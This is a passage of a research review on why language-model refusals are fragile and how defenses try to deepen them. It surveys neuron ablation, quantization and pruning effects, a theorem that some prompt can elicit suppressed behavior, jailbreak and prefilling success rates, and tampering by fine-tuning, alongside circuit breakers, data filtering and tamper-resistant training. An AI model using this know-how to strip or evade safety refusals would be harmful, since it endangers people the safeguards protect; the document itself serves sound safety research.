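Measuring the gap only at the first token can also mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Perturbation Probing* selected a set of neurons at each of four positions in the opening of a refusal, and the sets barely overlapped. Ablating one of these sets led to compliance on 14 of 16 prompts, while ablating all four together did so on only one. Removing more safety neurons therefore does not always make a model less safe, though the paper does not explain why.

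### Four kinds of disturbance

| Source | What it can change | What suppression implies |
|---|---|---|
| User with prompts only | The input, and through it the activations | Some prompt may tip the balance, but a small circuit does not show that one exists |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The weights, through training examples | A little training may be enough, whether or not the circuit is small |
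| Holder of the weights | Anything in the network | No refusal mechanism in the weights is secure if the capability survives |
| Quantization, pruning or noise | Many weights or activations at once, without aiming at refusal | Refusals may weaken or become firmer |

The argument works best for someone who has the weights, such as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. If the capability survives, this person can restore harmful answers through further training, even when refusal is spread across the whole network. Refusal is easier to remove when it is confined to a small circuit, but the argument depends mainly on the premise that the capability survives.

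A customer of a fine-tuning service usually cannot see or edit individual weights. The provider can screen the training examples and test the finished model. Screening is only a partial solution because harmless examples can also weaken refusals, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. Those experiments also give little reason to attribute this weakening to a small circuit, since freezing the weights most important for safety mostly failed to help.

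Ablation results are weak evidence of what a user can achieve with prompts alone. The user can't set a chosen neuron to zero, only supply text, and the neuron's activation depends on everything the network computes from that text. Under cancellation, a prompt could make the model answer by weakening the suppressing contribution or strengthening the promoting one, but finding such a prompt is a separate problem from finding the neurons. Researchers have seen adversarial text weaken activation along the refusal direction, so the first is possible in at least some models.

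### Accidental damage

It might seem that a small circuit is also vulnerable to accidents, but random damage is unlikely to hit it hard. Suppose 50 neurons contribute equally to refusal and an accident disables each neuron in the network with probability $q$. The expected share of the refusal contribution lost is $q$, just as it would be with 5,000 neurons. Only the spread around that average depends on the number of neurons $k$:

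$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}}$$

If $q$ is 10%, the standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points for 50 neurons and 0.4 for 5,000. Losing more than half of the contribution by chance is therefore extremely unlikely in both cases. This agrees with the random controls in earlier experiments, which barely affected refusal.

If refusal instead depends on cancellation, it should be sensitive to errors in either contribution, because the score is a small difference between two large numbers. In the earlier worked example, contributions of +5 and −8 gave an answering score of −3. If damage shrinks both by the same fraction, the score moves toward zero but stays negative, and the model still refuses. If each contribution instead has an independent random error of 25%, the score has a standard deviation of about 2.4. The score would then be above zero about 10% of the time,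 and the model would answer. A score of −3 from a single contribution with the same relative error would have a standard deviation of only 0.75 and would almost never change sign.

Cancellation therefore predicts that accidental damage can weaken refusals before it does much harm to other abilities. It also predicts that damage can strengthen refusals, if it affects the parameters that promote compliance more than those that suppress it. Because either outcome fits, the prediction is hard to refute. A fair test would measure both contributions before and after the damage.

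Quantization is the most common source of such damage. It stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding by Kharinaev and colleagues that quantization can erase safety behavior while perplexity stays low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a low value suggests that general ability is intact. The same paper cites work in which quantization restored up to 83% of the information that unlearning had suppressed.

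Quantization does not simply turn an aligned model back into its base model, even when safety training changes weights by less than one step, the gap between adjacent quantized values. If a weight has moved by a tenth of a step, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that it now rounds to a different value, in which case the change grows to a full step. Rounding therefore removes most of the individual changes, but their total survives on average, with added noise.

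The results vary widely between models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 11 models while quantizing only the cache, which stores earlier attention results for reuse with each new token. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost refusals although its perplexity rose by only about 3%. A Qwen model's refusals collapsed at 6 bits, but its perplexity rose 1,803-fold, so the whole model had broken. In Llama-3.1 at 3 bits, only 1.7% of refusals turned into compliance, even though perplexity climbed to 31.0.

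Severe quantization can also make a model refuse harmless prompts and comply with harmful ones at the same time. At 2 bits, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 2.0%, and complied with harmful requests in 54.9% of the cases tested for lost refusals. The model had lost much of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, whereas a shift toward complying would have reduced its refusals of harmless prompts. This loss fits damage to the recognition of harm at least as well as damage to a suppressing component.

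*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken or strengthen refusal, and cites Hong and colleagues (2024), who found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. As the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) indicates, good performance on ordinary tasks does not guarantee that refusals survived compression, so developers need to retest them after compressing a model.

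This evidence does not show that refusals are uniquely delicate. Perplexity is an average over many tokens and changes gradually, while a refusal can flip when one score crosses zero. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) suggests that other abilities also differ in how soon they fail. A fair test would compare refusals with a harmless ability that depends on an equally close decision, and tests that inject noise need the same control. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which compares quantization with matched perturbations, cites earlier work in which injected noise degraded safety guardrails.

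Most methods for pruning a network to save computation keep the parts that matter for ordinary text, so they could discard components that are active mainly on harmful requests. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) tested this in Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT by pruning 30% of the input channels in selected layers, with and without protecting the channels most active on harmful prompts.

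In one model, the refusal rate was 32% after random pruning, 38% after ordinary pruning and 57% after pruning that protected the channels active on harmful prompts. (The paper labels this model Llama-2 but gives that name to two sets of results.) In the other two models, protection raised the refusal rate by 37% and 13% in relative terms compared with ordinary pruning. These channels evidently help preserve refusals. But ordinary pruning damaged refusals less than random pruning did in all three models, so there is no sign that it specifically targeted safety. The study also did not measure losses in general knowledge or reasoning, so it cannot show that refusals failed first.

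Pruning can also appear to make models safer. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) describes work by Hasan and colleagues in which pruning helped models resist prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Cancellation would explain this if pruning damaged the promoting components more than the suppressing ones. But the pruned models may just have been worse at following elaborate instructions. Similarly, Patel and colleagues found that heavy pruning made their models' text less toxic, but they warn that this may be only because the text became flatter and less coherent.

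### Behavior Expectation Bounds

We can learn little from ablation about what users can do with prompts alone, but a theorem covers this case. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds.

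The framework gives every sentence $s$ a score $B(s)$ from −1, very bad, to +1, very good. It then writes the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

$\mathbb{P}_-$ is a badly behaved source of text, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Both sources are distributions over whole texts, not the promoting and suppressing components of a network. The theorem applies equally to cancellation, gating and dampening.

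Two further assumptions are necessary. After any prompt, the average score of the next sentence from $\mathbb{P}_-$ must be at most some negative number $\gamma$. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. On text that $\mathbb{P}_-$ has produced, each new sentence must favor $\mathbb{P}_-$ over $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}_-}\left[\log\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}\right] > \beta$$

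The theorem then states that for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that the number of sentences this prompt needs is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad source is no longer $\alpha$ but

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}}$$

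A prompt that is much more typical of $\mathbb{P}_-$ makes the second fraction in the denominator tiny, so the weight approaches 1 and the model continues as $\mathbb{P}_-$ would. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about $e^\beta$.

Suppose $\log(1/\alpha) = 18$, so the bad source starts with a weight of about 1 in 66 million, and $\beta = 6$. A three-sentence prompt brings the odds to about even, and a fourth sentence raises them to about 400 to 1. Making the behavior a million times rarer would lengthen the necessary prompt by only 2.3 sentences. If $\alpha$ were exactly zero, no prompt of any length would elicit the behavior, so the theorem separates reducing a behavior from removing it.

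Wolf and colleagues tested these dynamics on Llama-2-13B-chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for $\mathbb{P}_-$. After about three sentences of text from this copy, the original model's behavior moved toward the copy's. Placing an instruction to behave well before the text delayed the change by about one sentence. In the theory, such an instruction also only lengthens the prompt needed to change the model's behavior, in proportion to the instruction's length. Choosing the best of $n$ responses lengthens that prompt by just $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences.

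The researchers also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the aligned model as in the base model. They therefore conjecture that safety training might make bad behavior rarer but easier to pick out with a prompt.

### Objections to the assumptions

The mixture assumption is more demanding than it looks. Any distribution can be written as some mixture, but a fixed $\alpha$ implies that for texts of every length,

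$$\mathbb{P}(s) \ge \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-(s)$$

Once a text has gone badly for long enough, the model must therefore keep continuing it badly. Suppose training taught the model to return to good behavior at every sentence, whatever came before. With each further bad sentence, the model's probability for the text would then shrink relative to that of $\mathbb{P}_-$. No fixed $\alpha$ would satisfy the inequality for all lengths, and the theorem would not apply. Current models do tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, so the assumption may describe them fairly well. But it need not hold for every model, and some newer training methods are designed to break this tendency.

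The theorem also treats the prompt and the response as one text from the same source. Chat models receive markers that separate the user's words from their own, and developers train them to respond to bad text without continuing it. A chat model could therefore refuse even if it identifies the user's message as very typical of $\mathbb{P}_-$. The experiment on Llama-2 suggests that the markers did not prevent the effect in that model. However, it tested disagreeableness and, in a second test, statements against immigration, not instructions for causing serious harm.

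Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They could not extract the true $\mathbb{P}_-$ from a model, so they trained a substitute. Their result concerns only the next sentence, and a single bad sentence is far from a competent harmful answer. The theorem proves that a prompt exists, but an ordinary user may not be able to find it. A service can also limit prompt length, although a limit of a few sentences would make most services useless.

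Su and colleagues criticize the single-sentence view and prove a different result. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that alignment leaves harmful answers among the possible outputs and that the attacker can shift the output probabilities by up to a distance $\epsilon$. The chance that a successful prompt exists is then at least

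$$1-\gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with $\epsilon$ and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The number $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the region that is safe even from such an attacker. If it is large enough, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The result therefore says least about the best-protected models. It also assumes the second premise of the fragility argument, that the capability survives, so it cannot serve as evidence for it.

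*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats part of the network's computation as an analytic function instead of using the mixture. An analytic function is a very smooth function whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere in a connected domain. Such a function cannot exactly match one target on harmful inputs and a different, incompatible target on harmless ones. But safety does not require an exact match, because a close approximation may refuse every harmful request that anyone actually sends.

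### Larger models, closed models and outside safeguards

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against generalizing the location of refusal components, or the effect of an intervention, beyond the tested checkpoints. The same method found neurons that affect refusal in Gemma-3 but none in Gemma-2 or Gemma-4, so even the next version of a model may work differently. Similarly, *Perturbation Probing* found that in five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the share of the signal passing through the last feed-forward layer depended more on the model's generation than on its size.

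Size alone does not seem to protect open-weight models, at least up to about 72 billion parameters. Much less is known about the strongest closed models, because outside researchers can test their behavior but cannot ablate their components. The results of these tests depend heavily on the number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban's audit of public evidence gives Claude Opus 4.5 a robustness of 0.95 against a single attempt and 0.37 against 100, which corresponds to attack success rates of 5% and 63%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The 63% rate suggests that some requests are much harder to get past the model than others, although the two rates may come from different tests. Researchers cannot tell from either rate whether the model's refusals involve cancellation.

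Closed models also have safeguards outside the network, such as classifiers that check prompts and responses, and weakening a suppressing component does not disable these. Rao and Choudhury (2024) argue in *Jailbreak Paradox* that no perfect classifier of jailbreaks can exist, and that a weaker model cannot consistently detect when a stronger one has been jailbroken. An imperfect classifier can still help. If a model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, only 0.5% of harmful requests get through, provided the two fail independently. Attackers will look for prompts on which both fail, so the real figure is likely to be higher. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the classifier.

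## Methods that aim for deeper safety

Developers have also tried to make the model itself safer, so that protection does not depend on outside classifiers. They can make the suppressing contribution $N$ more negative, reduce the promoting contribution $P$ after pretraining, keep $P$ from forming, or stop later training from changing the balance between the two.

### Strengthening and spreading suppression

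The most direct way to strengthen suppression is to write it into the weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their version Rank-One Safety Injection. They compute a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then edit every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top$$

Here $\hat s$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For an input vector $a$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar w\cdot a)\,\hat s$ to the residual stream. Since $\bar w\cdot a$ is the average of the entries of the original output $Wa$, both the size and the sign of the added term depend on the input.

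The researchers edited nine aligned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Yi-6B-Chat's refusals of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while most of the other models had little room to improve. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 93.7% to 61.5% in Qwen2.5-3B. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, changed by at most 0.6 points. The smallest model's compliance with harmless instructions fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. These were everyday instructions, so the test may not detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

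The edit also brought back refusals in models that other developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. Those models must still have contained a usable refusal direction, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning can leave the refusal signal in place. But everything the edit adds lies along one direction, so it should be no harder to remove than the signal it strengthens.

Other methods train a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Li and colleagues, who built the artificial world of drugs and effects, describe two versions from earlier work. In one, the model produces a special token that discards everything it has written and restarts the response. In the other, it returns to the last safe point and keeps the harmless part of the response. Both address the weakness that prefilling exposes by adding a new reaction to harmful text, but they don't change the model's ability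 to write it.

Latent adversarial training tries to make refusal survive disturbances inside the network. In outline, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta,\,h+\delta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h$ for its activations and $\delta$ for a limited disturbance. The inner search finds the disturbance that makes the model behave worst, and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. A related method, ReFAT, simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training. If either method works as intended, refusal should no longer depend on a single fragile signal.

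Neither method provided much protection in the broadest independent test. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and recorded each model's highest StrongREJECT score. They counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%, because a broken model can appear harmful without being useful to anyone. Every model reached at least 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale, including the versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with these two methods. The undefended version reached 0.88.

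### Staged-Competence and per-token suppression

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026), Kumar, Smith and Yadav propose Staged-Competence, which changes the order in which DPO uses its training examples. Each example pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, and they compare both with the model's response to the same prompt before DPO training. A pair is easy if the model's response is already closer to the safe one. They sort the pairs from easy to hard, divide them into three stages, and introduce harder pairs gradually within each stage. After every stage, the current model replaces the frozen reference model in the DPO loss.

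The researchers started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with refusals already removed, so nearly all the safety they measured came from their own training. Compared with standard DPO on the same data, Staged-Competence lowered the average rate of harmful responses on three sets of harmful requests from 23.5% to 9.9%. It also lowered the average success rate of five kinds of prompt attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones stayed at or near zero, and scores on two tests of general ability changed by about three points at most.

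To see how far into a response the training reached, they measured per-token suppression on unsafe responses:

$$\delta(t) = \log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_1(t)}$$

Here $p_0(t)$ and $p_1(t)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the token at position $t$ of an unsafe response before and after safety training, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A positive value means that safety training has made the unsafe token less likely, even though the response is already unsafe up to that point. At positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence, so a typical unsafe token became about 27 and 8,100 times less likely, respectively.

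Standard DPO already trains $\delta(t)$ to rise, which makes the increase less surprising. Summed over a whole response, $\delta(t)$ equals $-r(x,y_-)$ from the DPO loss, with the unaligned model as the reference. The rise normally slows as the loss flattens. Replacing the reference model resets the comparison and makes the loss steep again, so training in three stages produces three periods of large gradients. Consistent with this, total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. A fairer comparison would give standard DPO the same number of resets without the easy-to-hard ordering.

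The deeper suppression helps against prefilling attacks, which supply a harmful opening for the model to continue. Under these attacks, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate was 60.0% after standard DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence. The reductions in Llama (41.6% to 29.1%) and Yi (34.2% to 15.3%) were smaller. But $\delta(t)$ describes output probabilities, so it can't show whether the training strengthened suppressing components, weakened promoting ones or closed a gate. It also gives little information about fine-tuning, which can change all the token positions at once.

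### Disabling the harmful side

If particular weights promote harmful answers, a developer could delete them. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, tried this on Mistral models. They collected safe and unsafe responses from the model itself and scored each weight by its size times the strength of the input it received while the model processed the response. They then looked for weights with high scores on unsafe responses relative to safe ones:

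$$I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Like other unsigned scores, this one can also pick out weights that oppose the unsafe response. The researchers compensate by trying several sequences of deletions and using the model's losses on safe and unsafe text to choose among them.

Deleting about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B-Instruct cut unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.17%. Four kinds of prompt attack had succeeded 46% to 54% of the time, and afterward they succeeded 1% to 22% of the time. However, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the model's score for general conversation fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. In two larger Mistral models, unsafe responses fell to about 4%, with smaller increases in unnecessary refusals.

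The pruned model predicted the text of unsafe prompts as well as before, so it probably still understood them. It assigned a much lower probability to the first token of an unsafe response and a higher probability to refusal phrases. All the deletions were in the matrices that write to the residual stream. These results would be expected if pruning removed contributions that promote unsafe responses and left those that suppress them, but the rise in unnecessary refusals suggests a more general shift toward refusing. Deleting weights does not guarantee that the capability is gone. Orgad and colleagues also deleted weights involved in producing harmful answers, and a few harmful examples restored much of what the models had lost.

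Circuit breakers change activations instead of deleting weights. The developer adds small trainable matrices at several layers and trains them to keep the activations on harmless text unchanged. The training is also meant to make the activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones, so that later layers no longer receive the information needed to continue the answer.

By construction, circuit breaking adds matrices to the model instead of removing the capability. It looks like cancellation at the edited layers, where the new matrices offset the old signal, and like gating at later layers, where the components that would write the answer receive nothing to act on. Le and colleagues found that their password still unlocked a circuit-broken model, and that removing the added matrices returned the model to its earlier locked state.

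*Deep Ignorance* used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological threats in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. It tested them alone and combined with latent adversarial training, which was meant to make the knowledge harder to recover. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression in both versions. That text was not about biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights, as it did after most of the unlearning methods discussed earlier.

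Measurements of circuit breakers also vary widely between studies. In Si and colleagues' test, a circuit-broken Mistral-7B gave no unsafe responses but refused every harmless test prompt, while their circuit breakers had almost no effect on the two larger Mistral models. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the public circuit-broken version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.76 points higher in conversation than the original model. When the researchers repeated the training from the published recipe, the score fell by 0.18 instead, and they did not find out why the public version had improved.

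Resistance to attack depends just as much on the details of the test. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compared circuit breakers with a similar defense, RepBend, under several configurations of one attack on the model's internal inputs. Under one configuration, the attack succeeded 2% of the time against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend. Under another, the rates were 12% and 2%. The attack never succeeded more than 2% of the time against the paper's own defense. But when Hossain and colleagues tested that defense against malicious tampering, the defended model's average harmfulness was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

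### Keeping the harmful side from forming

A model doesn't need to suppress knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* tested this approach by filtering documents about biological threats out of the training data, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged the documents, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of them. The stricter version, which skipped the recheck, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

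The filtered models still substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. The Wikipedia training that undid circuit breakers did not change the filtered models' scores. Of the four accounts in the earlier table, erasure is the only one in which restoring an answer requires much retraining, and a capability that never formed behaves the same way.

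Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. The researchers acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run many more, and that suitable data may be harder to obtain than computing power. They also tested their own models, so their result doesn't rule out better attacks than the ones they tried.

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The gap grew with model size.

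A filtered model already understands language and related subjects, so later training only has to supply what is missing. The 7,000-fold figure therefore doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. In a direct test of adversarial fine-tuning, the token-filtered model was about 10 times as robust as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

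Labeling every dangerous document or token correctly is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that deliberately stores unwanted knowledge in reserved parameters, so that the developer knows where it is and can remove it later. Text labeled as unwanted updates only those parameters. Unlabeled text on the same subject also mainly changed the reserved parameters. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology and harmed other knowledge less than filtering did.

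### What filtering cannot cover

Filtering training data removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge if it appears in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of the defenses tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

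Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. Models trained on data filtered for generally harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such tendencies require little specific knowledge, so a model can acquire them from many kinds of text. Adding false documents about biological threats to the training data did not help either, and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

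Filtering also cannot stop a model from working out harmful answers from harmless text. In Li and colleagues' artificial world, the filtered models described earlier answered 30.6% of harmful requests when the researchers supplied the opening. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes brought this rate close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. For example, the model could not explain side effects because it had never read about them.

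Li and colleagues therefore add safety material to pretraining instead of only removing harmful material. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a short verdict after each one on whether it is safe. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. A model trained on this text learns to produce verdicts on its own output as it writes and to stop after an unsafe one. In the artificial world, this reduced the rate of harmful answers after a supplied opening to 7.6%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

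They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text with these verdicts. Its attack success rate was zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Two models trained without regular verdicts had rates above 75% after harmful fine-tuning. Adding the verdicts only after pretraining worked less well, because harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit.

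Those results depend on the company running the model to mix a few safety examples into the customer's data and to prompt the model for a verdict. Without these measures, attack success rose to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The method acts during pretraining, but it builds a monitor into the model and leaves the harmful capability in place. It therefore strengthens suppression more than it prevents the harmful side from forming.

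### Protecting safety during later training

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attempts to retrain it. TAR, the best-known method, simulates such attempts during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterward. In outline, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$. The second term penalizes the loss of ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

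Hossain and colleagues found that the public TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a maximum harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before tampering, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the requested answer format accounted for 0.08 of this drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. StrongREJECT, the harmfulness measure, also scores the quality of harmful answers, so TAR's lower harmfulness may partly reflect a less capable model. When the researchers applied TAR themselves, average harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79 in the same model and did not fall in two others.

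Some defenses work better against weaker tampering. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defense against an attack with few harmful examples, harmfulness in Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. In the Llama-3-8B base model, it fell only to 0.41. Full-strength harmful fine-tuning still defeated the defense in every model they tested. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines the same general problem, that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

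A developer who controls the later training has more options. Freezing safety-critical weights often fails, as earlier experiments showed, possibly because safety is spread over many weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, an October 2026 paper, therefore describe the weights in different coordinates before deciding what to freeze. For a weight matrix $W$, let $H$ contain its inputs while the model processes harmful prompts and refusals. They compute

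$$HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top, \qquad \widetilde W = WU$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strong the inputs are along each one, and $\Sigma$ records these strengths. Each column of $\widetilde W$ describes how $W$ responds to one direction. Rewriting $W$ as $\widetilde W$ doesn't change the model's behavior, because multiplying $\widetilde W$ by $U^\top$ gives back $W$. The researchers then freeze the 10% of entries in $\widetilde W$ that most affect refusals and train the rest on the new task.

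In a Llama-2-7B model with added safety training, four kinds of harmful prompt succeeded 53.8% of the time on average after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered the rate to 34.0%, and freezing half of them lowered it to 18.4%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7%.

Changing coordinates helped less in another comparison. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 20.8% with no protection, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with the new method. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary freezing. The new method also gave the lowest mathematics accuracy, at 39.0%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary freezing and 41.2% for no protection.

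It is also unclear how much the freezing contributes once the coordinates have changed. Freezing 1% of the entries gave an attack success rate of 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%. Common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately, so changing the coordinates can alter the outcome even if nothing is frozen. Training in the new coordinates without freezing anything would isolate this effect. In other models, the benefit ranged from large (the attack success rate fell from 10.0% to 1.4% in Llama-2-13B-Chat) to small (5.4% to 5.0% in Gemma-2-9B).

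### The methods on equal terms

No single experiment compares all four groups, and the figures below come from different models and tests. They show what each approach tends to protect and its drawbacks.

| Approach | Resistance to prompts | Resistance to fine-tuning | Unnecessary refusals | Lost utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen suppression | Moderate to good: average attack success 37.4% to 20.9% with Staged-Competence | Poor for latent adversarial training and ReFAT | Near zero with Staged-Competence, up to 7 points more with Rank-One Safety Injection | Small |
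| Disable the harmful side | Good in some models, but uneven | Poor: harmless text undid circuit breakers | Often high: 22.7% to 46.0% with pruning | Small to moderate |
| Filter pretraining data | Good for missing facts, poor if the prompt supplies them | Best: substantial resistance after 10,000 steps | Filtering itself teaches no refusals | Legitimate uses of the removed subject |
| Protect later training | Better after harmless fine-tuning: 20.8% to 6.9% with new coordinates | Weak against determined tampering | Little evidence | Small with new coordinates, severe with TAR |

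The fine-tuning column mixes two measurements. Hossain and colleagues tested whether models would comply with harmful requests, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether they could answer factual questions. A filtered model might soon become willing to help and still lack the facts to do so. That ignorance is useful protection against dangers that depend on specialized knowledge, but it protects much less against harassment or hate speech, which require little of it.

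*Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct comparison, because it applied filtering and circuit breakers to models of the same design. Neither method affected general ability much. Circuit breakers were slightly better at preventing correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The difference was clearer after further training, which restored the knowledge that circuit breakers had suppressed much faster than it taught a filtered model what it had never learned.

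Greater size did not protect models from fine-tuning or ablation. In Hossain and colleagues' preliminary tests of larger undefended models, harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A larger model that keeps its knowledge can also give better answers to harmful requests once it stops refusing.
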